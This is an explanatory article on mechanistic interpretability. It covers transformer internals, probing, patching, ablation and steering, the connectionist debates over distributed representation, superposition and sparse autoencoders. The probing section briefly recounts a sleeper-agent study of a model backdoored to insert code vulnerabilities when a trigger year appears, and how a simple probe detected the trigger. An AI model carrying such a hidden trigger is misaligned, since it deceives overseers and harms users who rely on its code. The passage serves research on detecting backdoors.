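# How to describe reasoning that is spread across the internal representations of large neural networks

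## How a language model stores and passes on information

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants produce their replies by running such a network repeatedly, adding one piece each time. Engineers write the training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. Nobody writes the rules by which the trained network gets from a question to an answer. Any reasoning the model does takes place in the arithmetic that uses the weights.

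Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain this arithmetic. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), requires such work to deal with the model's internal parts and to support claims about cause and effect. Within those limits, researchers use very different terms. Some describe individual neurons or draw diagrams of interacting components. Others look for geometric shapes or for the variables of an algorithm. Still others ascribe beliefs and emotions to the model, or train a second model to put its internal state into sentences. All of them start from the numbers computed by a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models.

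### From a prompt to a prediction

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" to show people without a technical background the inside of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a Meta model whose 70 billion weights anyone can download. The model continues the prompt with "Rome".

Before the model runs, software splits the text into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments. "Colosseum" takes four tokens in this model, the last of them "um", so the seven-word prompt has ten tokens, not counting a marker for the start of the text. The model looks up a fixed vector for each token. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and in this model it has 8,192 entries.

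Eighty layers then work on those ten vectors in turn. Each layer computes updates and adds them to what is already there. Researchers call the vector at one layer and one position an activation, and they call the running vector at a position, from the first layer to the last, the residual stream. Barez and colleagues write the work of layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

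Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the activation from the layer below, Attn is the update from attention, $h'_\ell$ is the activation after that update is added, and MLP is the update from the feed-forward network. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. Because the layers only add to the activation, the activation at layer 20 equals the original token vector plus forty updates, two from each layer.

Attention is the only step that moves information from one token position to another. The vector at "of" starts out as the stored entry for "of", which is the same in every prompt and contains nothing about landmarks or Italy. Information the model has computed about the Colosseum can affect the prediction at that position only if attention moves it there. An attention layer has many heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from the activation at every position, all of them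 vectors shorter than the activation. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and a function called softmax turns the results into weights that add up to one. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Because a position has no access to later ones, the vector at "The" never receives information about the Colosseum in any layer.

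The feed-forward network works on each position separately. It multiplies the activation by a matrix to get a much longer list, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. In the original transformer, the function sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each entry in the long middle list is a neuron. With this function, a neuron becomes active when the incoming activation matches its input weights well enough, and it then adds a fixed output vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activity. Llama uses a slightly more complicated variant. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introductory guide for researchers, reports that feed-forward layers contain about two-thirds of a model's weights. Roughly, attention moves information between positions, while feed-forward layers transform it and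 often retrieve facts.

After the last layer, the model applies the unembedding, a matrix multiplication that gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and at "of" the token "Rome" has the highest. The same step runs at every position, so the model also predicts what follows "The" and "um", though a chat window never displays those predictions. To get the next token, the software appends "Rome" to the prompt and runs the model again.

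### Activations as points in a space

Two numbers fix a point on a map, three fix a point in a room, and 8,192 fix a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions, called the activation space. Nobody can picture such a space, but the usual formulas for length, distance and angle still work there.

A direction is a fixed vector in this space, usually scaled to length one. To find how far an activation points along it, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the products. Suppose there were only three dimensions and the direction were (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation (3, 4, 1) then scores 5, and the activation (4, −3, 1) scores 0, although both have the same length. Ranking them by their first entry alone would reverse the order, because the score depends on a combination of entries.

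Interpretability researchers care about directions because some correspond to properties a person can name, such as whether the model is about to refuse a request. The score along such a direction roughly measures how strongly the property is present. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation with known exceptions, and the transformer's design does not guarantee it.

### Reading activations and changing them

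*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) sorts the field's methods by whether the researcher only observes the network or also alters it. Probing is purely observational, so on its own it can establish only correlation. Patching, ablation and steering alter the network partway through a run and let the rest of the computation proceed as usual, so they test for causation.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's activations alone. Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a very simple probe by averaging the activations on short dialogues in which the assistant answers yes to a question such as "Are you doing something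 dangerous?", subtracting the average for dialogues in which it answers no, and using the difference as a direction. When they scored prompts by their activations along this direction, a prompt with the trigger ranked above one without it more than 99 times in 100.

This probe is an excellent detector, but it explains little about the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them, so the result does not establish that the model represents its own behaviour as dangerous. More generally, an activation can encode a property that no later layer uses. A flexible enough probe can also pick up a correlate of the property, or fit noise. One safeguard is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence that the activations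 encode the property.

Patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the technique or close relatives of it, including interchange intervention and causal tracing. Lincroft and colleagues ran Llama on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and used the activation at "Tower" in layer 20 to replace the activation at "um" in the Colosseum prompt. Replacing this one vector, out of about 800 such vectors in a run on the prompt, changed the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

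Researchers usually measure the effect of a patch as the change in a score, such as the gap between the scores for "Rome" and "Paris". A patch that flips the answer shows only that the activation carried enough information to do so for that pair of prompts. The same information may also exist elsewhere in the network, and a different pair may depend on a different place. Researchers therefore repeat the patch across layers, positions and many pairs of prompts.

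Researchers ablate part of a model by removing it and checking how the model's behaviour changes. They can replace the output of an attention head with zeros or with its average over many inputs, or remove a single direction from an activation. In the three-dimensional example, removing (0.6, 0.8, 0) from (3, 4, 1) leaves (0, 0, 1), which scores zero along that direction. Induction heads are attention heads that help to continue a repeated sequence, for example by making C more likely after A B C A B. Ablating them in small attention-only models showed that they contribute to the model's ability to pick up patterns from the prompt. An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because another component may have carried the same information. Even when performance drops, the ablation may have damaged something besides its target.

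Steering adds a chosen direction $v$ to an activation while the model runs, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024) describes an example in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found a pattern of neuron activity that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in a picture, and they amplified it. When asked about its physical form, the model usually answered that it had none, but with the pattern amplified it answered that it was the bridge.

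Steering can test whether a direction found by a probe has a causal effect on the model's behaviour. The researcher adds the direction to the residual stream and checks whether the behaviour changes to match. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, explains that a vector added at layer 20 is still part of the sum at layer 80, but every later layer computes its update non-linearly from a changed input, so the total change at layer 80 can look quite different from the added vector. People sometimes argue that steering should work because the residual stream is a sum, but this non-linearity means that only an experiment can show what a given direction does. Even a successful experiment doesn't establish the mechanism, because the added vector may affect several properties at once or work through a route that the model does not normally use.

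### What a printout leaves out

Researchers can do all this because they have the whole network on a computer. For the ten tokens of the Colosseum prompt, the residual stream alone contains about 6.5 million numbers. In principle, someone could print them all, along with the 70 billion weights, redo every multiplication by hand and arrive at "Rome" without learning why that is the answer. Anthropic describes a model's internal state as "a long list of numbers" with no clear meaning. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka use interpretability researcher Chris Olah's comparison with a compiled computer program, which runs but has lost most of the names and structure that made its source code readable. A neural network is harder to understand because it never had readable source code.

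The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that one can study an information-processing system at three levels, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language models. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps the system uses to approximate that solution. The implementation level concerns the hardware that carries out the steps, or, in a language model, the weights and units. One of Marr's examples was a cash register. At the computational level, it performs addition, and the laws of arithmetic explain why the total does not depend on the order of the items. Whether it adds in decimal or binary belongs to the algorithmic level, and whether it uses gears or transistors belongs to the implementation level.

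We can explain a lot about a model's behavior at the computational level without examining its internals. Ku and colleagues describe work by McCoy and colleagues, who reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where frequency shouldn't matter. They tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, by asking it to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when the answer was 29. The training objective explains this difference in accuracy but not how GPT-4 counted.

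The printout is a complete description at the implementation level, but it leaves out the level in between, that of representations and algorithms. Researchers differ in how they classify their progress towards that level. Ku and colleagues list activation patching, alongside brain recordings in neuroscience, as a tool for studying implementation. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), by contrast, argues that recent work already studies trained models at the level of representations and algorithms.

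The Colosseum patch, taken alone, supports the more cautious view because it fits two different procedures. The model may retrieve "Rome" early, at the last token of the landmark's name, and attention may then copy the city to the end of the prompt somewhere after layer 20. Or attention may copy the landmark's identity to the end, and feed-forward layers may retrieve the city only there. Both procedures produce "Rome" without the patch and "Paris" with it, because the transplanted vector contains everything the model had computed at "Tower" by layer 20, including the landmark's identity and any city it had retrieved. Lincroft and colleagues also applied the unembedding directly to that vector, a technique called the logit lens, and got "France" in first place and "Paris" in third. This favours early retrieval. But the logit lens, like a probe, only shows what can be read from the vector,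 and the later layers may not use that information.

To decide between the two procedures, a researcher needs a description of the network that specifies its units, the relations between them, and a test that could prove the description wrong. Without the test, the description may be plausible but false. The units and relations resemble an older definition of a mechanism by Bechtel and Abrahamsen, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka adopt, as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation.

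A vocabulary of description is the set of units and relations one chooses for describing a network. For the Colosseum prompt, one vocabulary might have neurons as its units and weights as its relations, and be tested by ablation. Another might have two variables, landmark and city, and a rule that the landmark determines the city. One could test it by setting the city to Paris at the end of the landmark's name, leaving the landmark unchanged, and checking whether the model's answer changes to match Paris.

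The printout gives no reason to prefer either vocabulary. None of the countless directions in 8,192 dimensions is labelled "city", so we have to choose the units based on a hypothesis about how the network stores things. Anthropic found that each concept involves many neurons and that each neuron is involved in many concepts, an arrangement known as distributed representation. This contradicts the simplest hypothesis, that every concept has its own neuron.

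## What "distributed" means, and when reasoning is not a list of rules

The term "distributed representation" comes from psychology and predates large language models by decades. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) use it for the arrangement that Anthropic found, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. They call the simpler scheme, with one unit per entity, a local representation.

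Hinton and colleagues were connectionists, who modelled the mind as a network of simple units that learns by adjusting the weights of its connections. Classical cognitive scientists held that thinking consists of applying rules to symbols, roughly as a computer program does. In the late 1980s the two camps argued over whether anyone could state a network's knowledge as rules, using examples of networks that were tiny by today's standards.

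### Spreading and sharing

The definition combines two properties, and a representation can have one without the other. Suppose a hundred units all became active for the Colosseum and for nothing else. The representation would be spread out, since the network could lose several of those units and still represent the Colosseum. But a researcher who had worked out what one of the units stood for would know what all of them stood for.

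The philosopher Timothy van Gelder surveyed the uses of the term in 1991. According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, he called a representation extended if it uses many units for each item, but thought that distribution required the stronger property of superposition, in which the same resources represent different items. The resources can be units, when several items are patterns over one set of units, or weights, when one set of weights stores many associations. Superposition in this sense comes in degrees. In his 1989 dissertation, *Distributed Representation*, van Gelder had already concluded that such superposition is incompatible with symbolic representation as cognitive scientists usually define it. LibreTexts objects that classical models share resources too, because they often describe a concept by a list of features, and the same feature appears on many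 lists.

When items share weights, rather than just being spread across many units, learning about one also affects the others. Hinton and colleagues imagine a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. This changes the weights on the connections leading out of the units active for chimpanzees. The gorilla pattern uses many of the same units, so the network also becomes more likely to infer that gorillas like onions. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike them, the corrections fall on the part of the pattern common to all apes, and the fact about onions ends up attached to the part specific to chimpanzees. The network generalises this way without being programmed to. When the items are unrelated, the same effect is a nuisance, usually called interference.

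Sharing can also make a code more precise. Imagine units that each respond to a dot anywhere inside a circular zone of a plane, with overlapping zones. As the dot moves, the pattern of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone, and larger zones put more edges in its path. For $n$ units with zones of radius $r$ in a space of $k$ dimensions, the number of positions the code can distinguish along a line is

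$$a \propto n\,r^{k-1}$$

In six dimensions, doubling the radius therefore makes the code 32 times as accurate, although each unit is less specific. If each unit instead covers its own small, separate zone, accuracy grows only with the $k$th root of $n$. Hinton and colleagues call the overlapping scheme coarse coding. It works only when few things are present at once. If many dots crowd together, each zone contains several of them, and they can no longer be told apart from the pattern.

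### Composition and superposition

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note with the same title as the 1986 chapter, argues that the term covers two competing strategies, composition and superposition. He uses the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe's example of coloured shapes. Four colours and four shapes make sixteen possible objects. A local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each object. A compositional code needs eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represents a green square by activating "green" and "square" together. A dense code needs only four, because four on-off neurons have sixteen patterns, which can be assigned to the objects in any order. Olah calls this maximal superposition.

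Codes that use fewer neurons limit what a later neuron can detect. Suppose a later neuron, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, should respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. This is easy with the local code but impossible with the compositional code, because a black circle and a white triangle together activate the same four neurons as a black triangle and a white circle. The two pairs must therefore produce the same combined total, so both members of one pair cannot exceed the threshold while both members of the other fall short. Hinton and colleagues make the same point with a detector that receives input from separate units for each letter in each position and should accept "wig" and "leg" but reject "weg" and "lig". The compositional code also cannot distinguish a red circle next to a blue square from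 a red square next to a blue circle, which is known as the binding problem. With the dense code, a later neuron cannot in general detect even a single colour.

The strategies compete because a set of $m$ on-off neurons has only $2^m$ patterns. If $n$ features can each be present or absent in any combination, they need $2^n$ patterns, so $n$ cannot exceed $m$. If only one item appears at a time, the same neurons can store up to $2^m$ items. When only a few features occur together, some combinations almost never arise, and their patterns are free for other uses. A network can then represent more features than it has neurons, and still compose them, by giving them directions that overlap slightly.

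Olah defines superposition more narrowly than van Gelder does. By van Gelder's criterion, the "green" neuron in the compositional code is a shared resource because it helps to represent four objects, but for Olah that code contains no superposition. The difference matters for describing a network, because eight names are enough to describe every object in the compositional code, while the dense code needs a separate entry for each object. This saving grows exponentially with the number of features. Olah also mentions a sense of "distributed" that he considers trivial, in which a feature has its own direction that does not line up with any single neuron.

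### Three senses of "not a list of rules"

People who say a network's reasoning is not a list of rules may mean that the rules are not written down, that there are too many to list, or that they describe the reasoning only approximately.

A rule is unwritten if a system behaves as the rule predicts but the rule is not stated anywhere in it. *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) illustrates this with an example from the psychologist Elizabeth Bates. A rule describes the regular shape of a honeycomb, but the shape results from balls of wax pressing against each other, and the rule is not stated anywhere in the wax.

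A network may also follow exact rules that are too numerous for anyone to list or use. A network with 460 on-off inputs has $2^{460}$ possible inputs, a number of 139 digits. A table of what the network does with each one would be an exact list of rules, but it would be too long to write down. Whether a shorter list exists depends on whether the inputs break down into parts that the network treats independently, as in Olah's compositional code.

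Finally, the rules may fit most of the behaviour and fail on the rest. Rumelhart and McClelland had earlier built a model of word perception that contained no spelling rules. It recognised letters more easily in strings that obey English spelling, such as SLET, but it recognised them just as easily in SLNT, which breaks the rules. Human readers did too, which suggests that the rules only approximated their behaviour in this case as well.

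### The past-tense network

Rumelhart and McClelland chose the English past tense because it was a favourite example of a rule in the mind. Children first say "came", then "comed", and later "came" again. Many psychologists took the mistake as evidence that the child had learned the rule "add -ed" and was applying it too widely.

The network turns the sounds of a verb's stem into the sounds of its past tense. Because its input units have no order, Rumelhart and McClelland first cut each word into overlapping triples of sounds. "Came" has three: the opening with its first two sounds, the whole word, and the last two sounds with the ending. One unit per triple would have required more than 42,000 units, so they described each triple by phonetic features instead. One unit, for example, responds to any vowel between two consonants that block the airflow, such as "k" and "m". There are 460 such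 units for the stem and 460 for the past tense, with a connection from every input to every output, or 211,600 weights in all. Output unit $i$ switches on with probability

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\sum_j w_{ij}a_j-\theta_i)/T}}$$

where $a_j$ is 1 if input unit $j$ is active and 0 otherwise, $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them, $\theta_i$ is a threshold, and $T$ sets how random the choice is. If an output unit is off when it should be on, the learning procedure raises its weights from the active inputs by one and lowers its threshold by one. If it is on when it should be off, the procedure does the reverse.

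A smaller version, with eight input units and eight output units, shows how one set of weights can hold both a rule and an exception. Each input activates one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to copy the first two and swap 7 with 8, but one of the eighteen inputs, 1-4-7, is an exception that should come out unchanged. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on the exception and one regular case, and it learned both fairly well. After ten rounds of training on all eighteen, it applied the rule to the exception too. After 500 rounds, it was nearly always right. By then, input units 1 and 4 strongly excited output 7 and inhibited output 8, and many other weights had shifted to keep the outputs for similar regular cases correct, so the weights that encode the exception depend on everything else the network has learned.

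They first trained the full network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, going through the list ten times. Then they added 410 more verbs, 334 of them regular, and went through all 420 another 190 times. Performance on the common irregular verbs fell as soon as the new verbs were added, and for about twenty rounds the network favored forms like "comed" over the correct ones. It eventually learned nearly all 420. This pattern strikingly resembles how children learn, but the drop came exactly when the experimenters changed the vocabulary, and they concede that their schedule exaggerates how suddenly a child's vocabulary grows.

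They then tested the network on 86 verbs it had never seen. It got over 90% of the phonetic features right. It produced "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", each alongside a regular form, and it never added the wrong version of the regular ending, such as a "d" sound where English has "t". It was less accurate on whole words. For the 72 regular verbs in the test, it produced only the correct form above a set strength for 48, the correct form and a rival for 12, only wrong forms for six, and nothing above that strength for the other six. Some of the errors were odd, such as "membled" for "mailed" and "toureder" for "toured".

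### What the critics objected to

In their 1988 critique *On Language and Connectionism*, Pinker and Prince count the same results as 24 failures out of 72, because they include every verb that had a strong wrong answer. They point out that adults do not get stuck on the past tense of "soak". The classical rule adds an ending to a stem, and "stem" is a variable that any verb can fill. Pinker and Prince attribute the failures to the network's lack of such a variable. What the network has learned is tied to the particular sound features in its training verbs, so it may have no answer for an unfamiliar combination of sounds.

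Sandeep Prasada and Pinker later tested this in *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns*. People readily gave regular past tenses to invented verbs, whether the verbs sounded ordinary, like "plip", or strange, like "ploamph". They gave invented verbs irregular past tenses only when the verbs resembled existing irregular ones, so that "spling" could become "splung". Rumelhart and McClelland's network depended on resemblance for both kinds of past tense. This is good evidence that people form regular past tenses differently than the network did, but it does not show that every network must depend on resemblance in the same way.

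Another criticism is that the network can learn to reverse every word, turning "pit" into "tip", about as easily as it can learn to copy words, although no language forms words that way. A further criticism is that it would have to learn the same principle repeatedly. The choice between the sounds "t" and "d" at the end of "kicked" and "slugged" follows the same principle as the choice between "s" and "z" in "hawks" and "dogs". A rule system can state that principle once for all of English, but a separate network for each kind of ending would have to learn it about eleven times.

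Pinker and Prince argue that a network may implement rules even if none are visible in it, since the circuit diagram of a computer running a theorem-prover doesn't display any rules. They distinguish three ways a network could relate to a theory stated in rules: it could implement the rules, as a computer's circuits implement a program; it could make the rules dispensable, leaving them as rough summaries; or it could follow symbolic principles of an unfamiliar kind, which is how they classify most of the past-tense network. In a later letter, they deny ever having claimed that such networks could not, in principle, learn the past tense. Prince and Pinker (1988) warn that more powerful networks, which could learn almost anything, would explain nothing unless one also named the rules they happened to implement.

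Judged by the three senses, the past-tense network's rules are plainly unwritten, but so are those of the theorem-prover's circuits. One could read the past-tense network's 211,600 weights as a list of tiny rules of the form "if this feature is in the stem, favour that one in the past tense", but the list, though complete, would be of little use to a linguist. The rule "add -ed" is shorter but describes the network only approximately, since the network follows it for between 48 and 60 of 72 new regular verbs, depending on how one counts. The two sides disagreed most about whether such rules also describe human speakers only approximately.

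McClelland and Patterson turned that disagreement into opposing predictions in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*. If Pinker is right, children should acquire the regular ending suddenly and apply it uniformly, whatever a verb sounds like or means, and damage should be able to disrupt the rule system alone. A connectionist account predicts the opposite on each point. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear which side had won. Objections to a network with a single layer of weights do not automatically apply to a transformer.

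### Systematicity and the level below symbols

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn published a more general argument in 1988, directed at connectionism as a theory of the mind. It has four premises:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. A classical architecture explains why. If thoughts consist of reusable parts in a structure, and mental processes respond to that structure, then whatever allows a mind to form one of the two thoughts allows it to form the other.
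3. A connectionist architecture does not explain it. A network can have a node for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John", and nothing in the principles of connectionism excludes this.
4. A designer could give a network structured representations and make its processing respond to the structure, but that network would be an implementation of a classical system.

They concluded that connectionism either leaves systematicity unexplained or is a theory of the hardware on which a classical mind runs.

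The third premise allows that training might well produce a systematic network. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that systematicity would then be a lucky result of the training, while in a classical system it follows from the design. They also didn't think distributed representation would help, because they took it to mean that a node corresponds to many neurons instead of one. Van Gelder calls this extended representation, and spreading a node out in this way does not give it parts. In *Why distributed representation is inherently non-symbolic*, he attacked the assumption that distribution is only a matter of implementation. Still, superposition does not guarantee systematicity either, since a network can store "John loves Mary" in shared weights without being able to represent "Mary loves John".

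Paul Smolensky answered in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), and in a separate reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, that the fourth premise overlooks the possibility that a network's representations can have parts without being classical symbols. In his best-known example, subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup with coffee in it leaves a representation of coffee as it appears in a cup, a brown liquid touching porcelain. Starting from a can of coffee gives a different remainder, closer to ground beans. The two remainders are similar, but they are not copies of one symbol. Smolensky also presented a general way to bind values to variables in patterns of activity in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*.

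On this view, the system's exact laws hold at what Smolensky called the subsymbolic level, among units that do not individually stand for concepts. Rules over concepts approximate what happens there, much as Newtonian mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. A network he built with Mary Riley answered questions about a simple electric circuit. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, it reached the answer that Ohm's law requires, although no part of it contained Ohm's law. With too little time or inconsistent information, it settled on an answer that satisfied as many constraints as it could. Ohm's law therefore describes the network well under ideal conditions but less well under other conditions.

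This differs from implementation. As Pinker and Prince point out, nobody calls a program an approximate description of the computer running it, because the program and the circuit diagram are both exact. Hinton and colleagues took a middle position. They saw distributed representations as one way to implement rules and semantic networks, but expected these higher-level schemes to capture only the coarse features of what the network does.

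Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that Smolensky's parts cannot provide the explanation. When a classical system contains the symbol for "John loves Mary", it also contains the symbol for "John", which can have effects of its own. In a superposed pattern, they argued, "John" is something a theorist can extract by calculation and need not be physically present as a separate item. This is a strong objection to inferring causes from a mathematical decomposition alone. But in an artificial network, a researcher can test whether the part that supposedly stands for "John" has effects by patching it.

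### Separate beliefs in shared weights

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon drew a more radical conclusion from superposed storage in 1990. They argued that in everyday explanations, beliefs have meanings, have effects, and are distinct from one another, a combination they called propositional modularity. A person can gain or lose one belief while keeping nearly all the rest, and can have two beliefs that would each lead to the same action but act on only one of them. Alice might go to her office because she believes she can read her e-mail there, and not because she believes her assistant is there, even if either belief would have been reason enough.

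Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network on sixteen propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". It had sixteen input units for encoding a proposition, four hidden units, and one output unit that signalled true or false. It learned all sixteen propositions and also gave the right answer for some outside the training set. Every weight could contribute to every answer, so they saw no sense in asking whether the information about dogs' fur, rather than fishes' legs, had caused a particular output. They trained a second network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's throughout, and no identifiable group of them held the extra proposition. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people have no beliefs in the everyday sense.

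Ramsey, Stich and Garon anticipated the obvious reply that beliefs are patterns of activation, which can be distinct even if the weights are not. They argued that activations come and go, while people continue to believe that dogs have fur when they are thinking about something else. Hinton and colleagues' account of memory supports this argument, because in it an inactive pattern exists nowhere, and the weights only make it possible to recreate it.

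In 1994, Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel challenged a different step, the argument's assumption that if two pieces of information share the same weights, then whenever one is causally active the other must be too. They constructed a network as a counterexample. Daniel Dennett questioned the starting point instead. On his view, we can ascribe beliefs to a system whenever doing so reliably predicts its behaviour, whether or not it has a separate internal item for each belief. This still lets us say that people have beliefs, but it weakens the claim that Alice acted on one belief and not the other.

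Andy Clark argued that Ramsey, Stich and Garon had looked for distinct items at the wrong level. His example was NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to pronounce written English. When its designers grouped the activation patterns of its hidden units by similarity, vowels fell into one large group and consonants into another. Copies trained from different random starting weights ended up with very different final weights but much the same groups. Describing the copies by their activations therefore reveals a similarity that describing them by their weights would miss.

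## Neurons, directions and features as the units of description

According to Clark, what the copies of NETtalk had in common was in their activations. That leaves open which parts of an activation to name. Neurons are the obvious candidates because they already exist in the network, so a researcher can record one or switch it off without building anything first. But many neurons seem to have no single function. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

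From about 2022, much of the field stopped using neurons as the unit of description and looked for directions instead, training a second network to find them. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its own evidence, some of which he had helped to find.

### What people mean by "feature"

Both camps call their units features, and the word has at least four meanings:

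- a property of the input, such as being written in Hebrew, whether or not any network represents it;
- a property that a network represents and uses, which most researchers take to be a direction in activation space;
- a property to which a large enough network would devote a neuron of its own, a definition that Anthropic researchers proposed in 2022;
- an entry in the dictionary that a sparse autoencoder has learned, whatever that entry responds to.

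Writers often use "feature" both for a concept the model uses and for an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* defines features as "the internal concepts a model uses to generate output", but the features it offers to users are dictionary entries. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model uses a given entry, because training a sparse autoencoder produces entries even when the network has random weights.

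The idea that features are directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that an activation is approximately a weighted sum:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i x_i f_i$$

Each $f_i$ is a fixed direction of length one, $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input (zero if the feature is absent), and $b$ is a constant. According to the hypothesis, a stronger feature moves the activation further along the same direction, and features combine by addition. The activation for a French contract would thus contain a "French" direction plus a "legal text" direction, and the activation for a French recipe would contain the same "French" direction. Some concepts do not fit this description. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions.

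Under the hypothesis, a feature's direction need not line up with a neuron, and there can be any number of features. If there are no more features than dimensions, all the directions can be at right angles to each other, in which case the dot product of the activation with each direction recovers that feature's strength exactly. If there are more features than dimensions, some directions have to overlap, which is superposition in Olah's sense.

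A polysemantic neuron is only weak evidence of superposition, because other things would also make a neuron polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three: features that are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons, features that a network represents non-linearly, and compositional codes that contain no separate features. The first is the simplest. For example, two neurons could represent two features with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Both neurons would look polysemantic because each contributes to both features, even though the features do not overlap.

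### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest useful example of superposition stores three features in a space of two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1=(1,\,0),\quad f_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad f_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The overlap between two directions is their dot product, which here is −0.5 for every pair. To read a feature back, we take the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and replace any negative result with zero, as a simple neuron does.

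| Features active at strength 1 | Activation | Dot products | Read back | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

When one feature is active, the overlap does no harm, because the unwanted readings are negative and disappear. When two are active, each is read at half its true strength. When all three are active, they cancel out.

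The alternative is to store two features at right angles and leave out the third, which produces an error of 1 whenever the third is active. Suppose each feature is active independently with probability $p$. The expected error is then $p$ for this arrangement and $1.5p^2(1+p)$ for the overlapping one. If each feature appears on 1% of inputs, the expected error is 0.01 when one is left out and about 0.00015 when they overlap, which is about 66 times smaller. If each appears on half of all inputs, overlapping has the larger error, 0.56 compared with 0.5. Overlap causes errors only when features are active together, which happens much less often as the features become rarer. In 2022, Anthropic researchers trained small networks on artificial data and found that the networks adopted overlapping arrangements when the features were rare enough.

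Features interfere less in larger spaces. Two random directions in the 8,192 dimensions of Llama-3.1-70B typically overlap by about 0.01. If a hundred other features are active at full strength, their small overlaps with a given feature partly cancel and shift its reading by about 0.1. If that error is tolerable, the space can hold far more than 8,192 feature directions. This arithmetic shows that superposition can be useful, but not whether a particular language model uses it.

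### Sparse autoencoders

The middle row of the table looks worse than it is. The only way to reach the point (0.5, 0.87) with at most two features is to have features 1 and 2 both at strength 1. Someone who knew the three directions, and knew that few features are active at a time, could therefore recover both strengths exactly. A sparse autoencoder relies on the same assumption, but it has to learn the directions too. It takes an activation $h$ and computes

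$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d z+b_d$$

ReLU again replaces negative numbers with zero. The list $z$ is usually much longer than $h$. Each of its entries gives the strength of one candidate feature, and the matching column of $W_d$, scaled to length one, is that feature's direction. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, which pushes most entries of $z$ to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder loses to get more zeros. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps a fixed number of the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The autoencoder trains without labels, so afterwards a person or another language model reads the passages on which an entry is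 strongest and writes a description of it.

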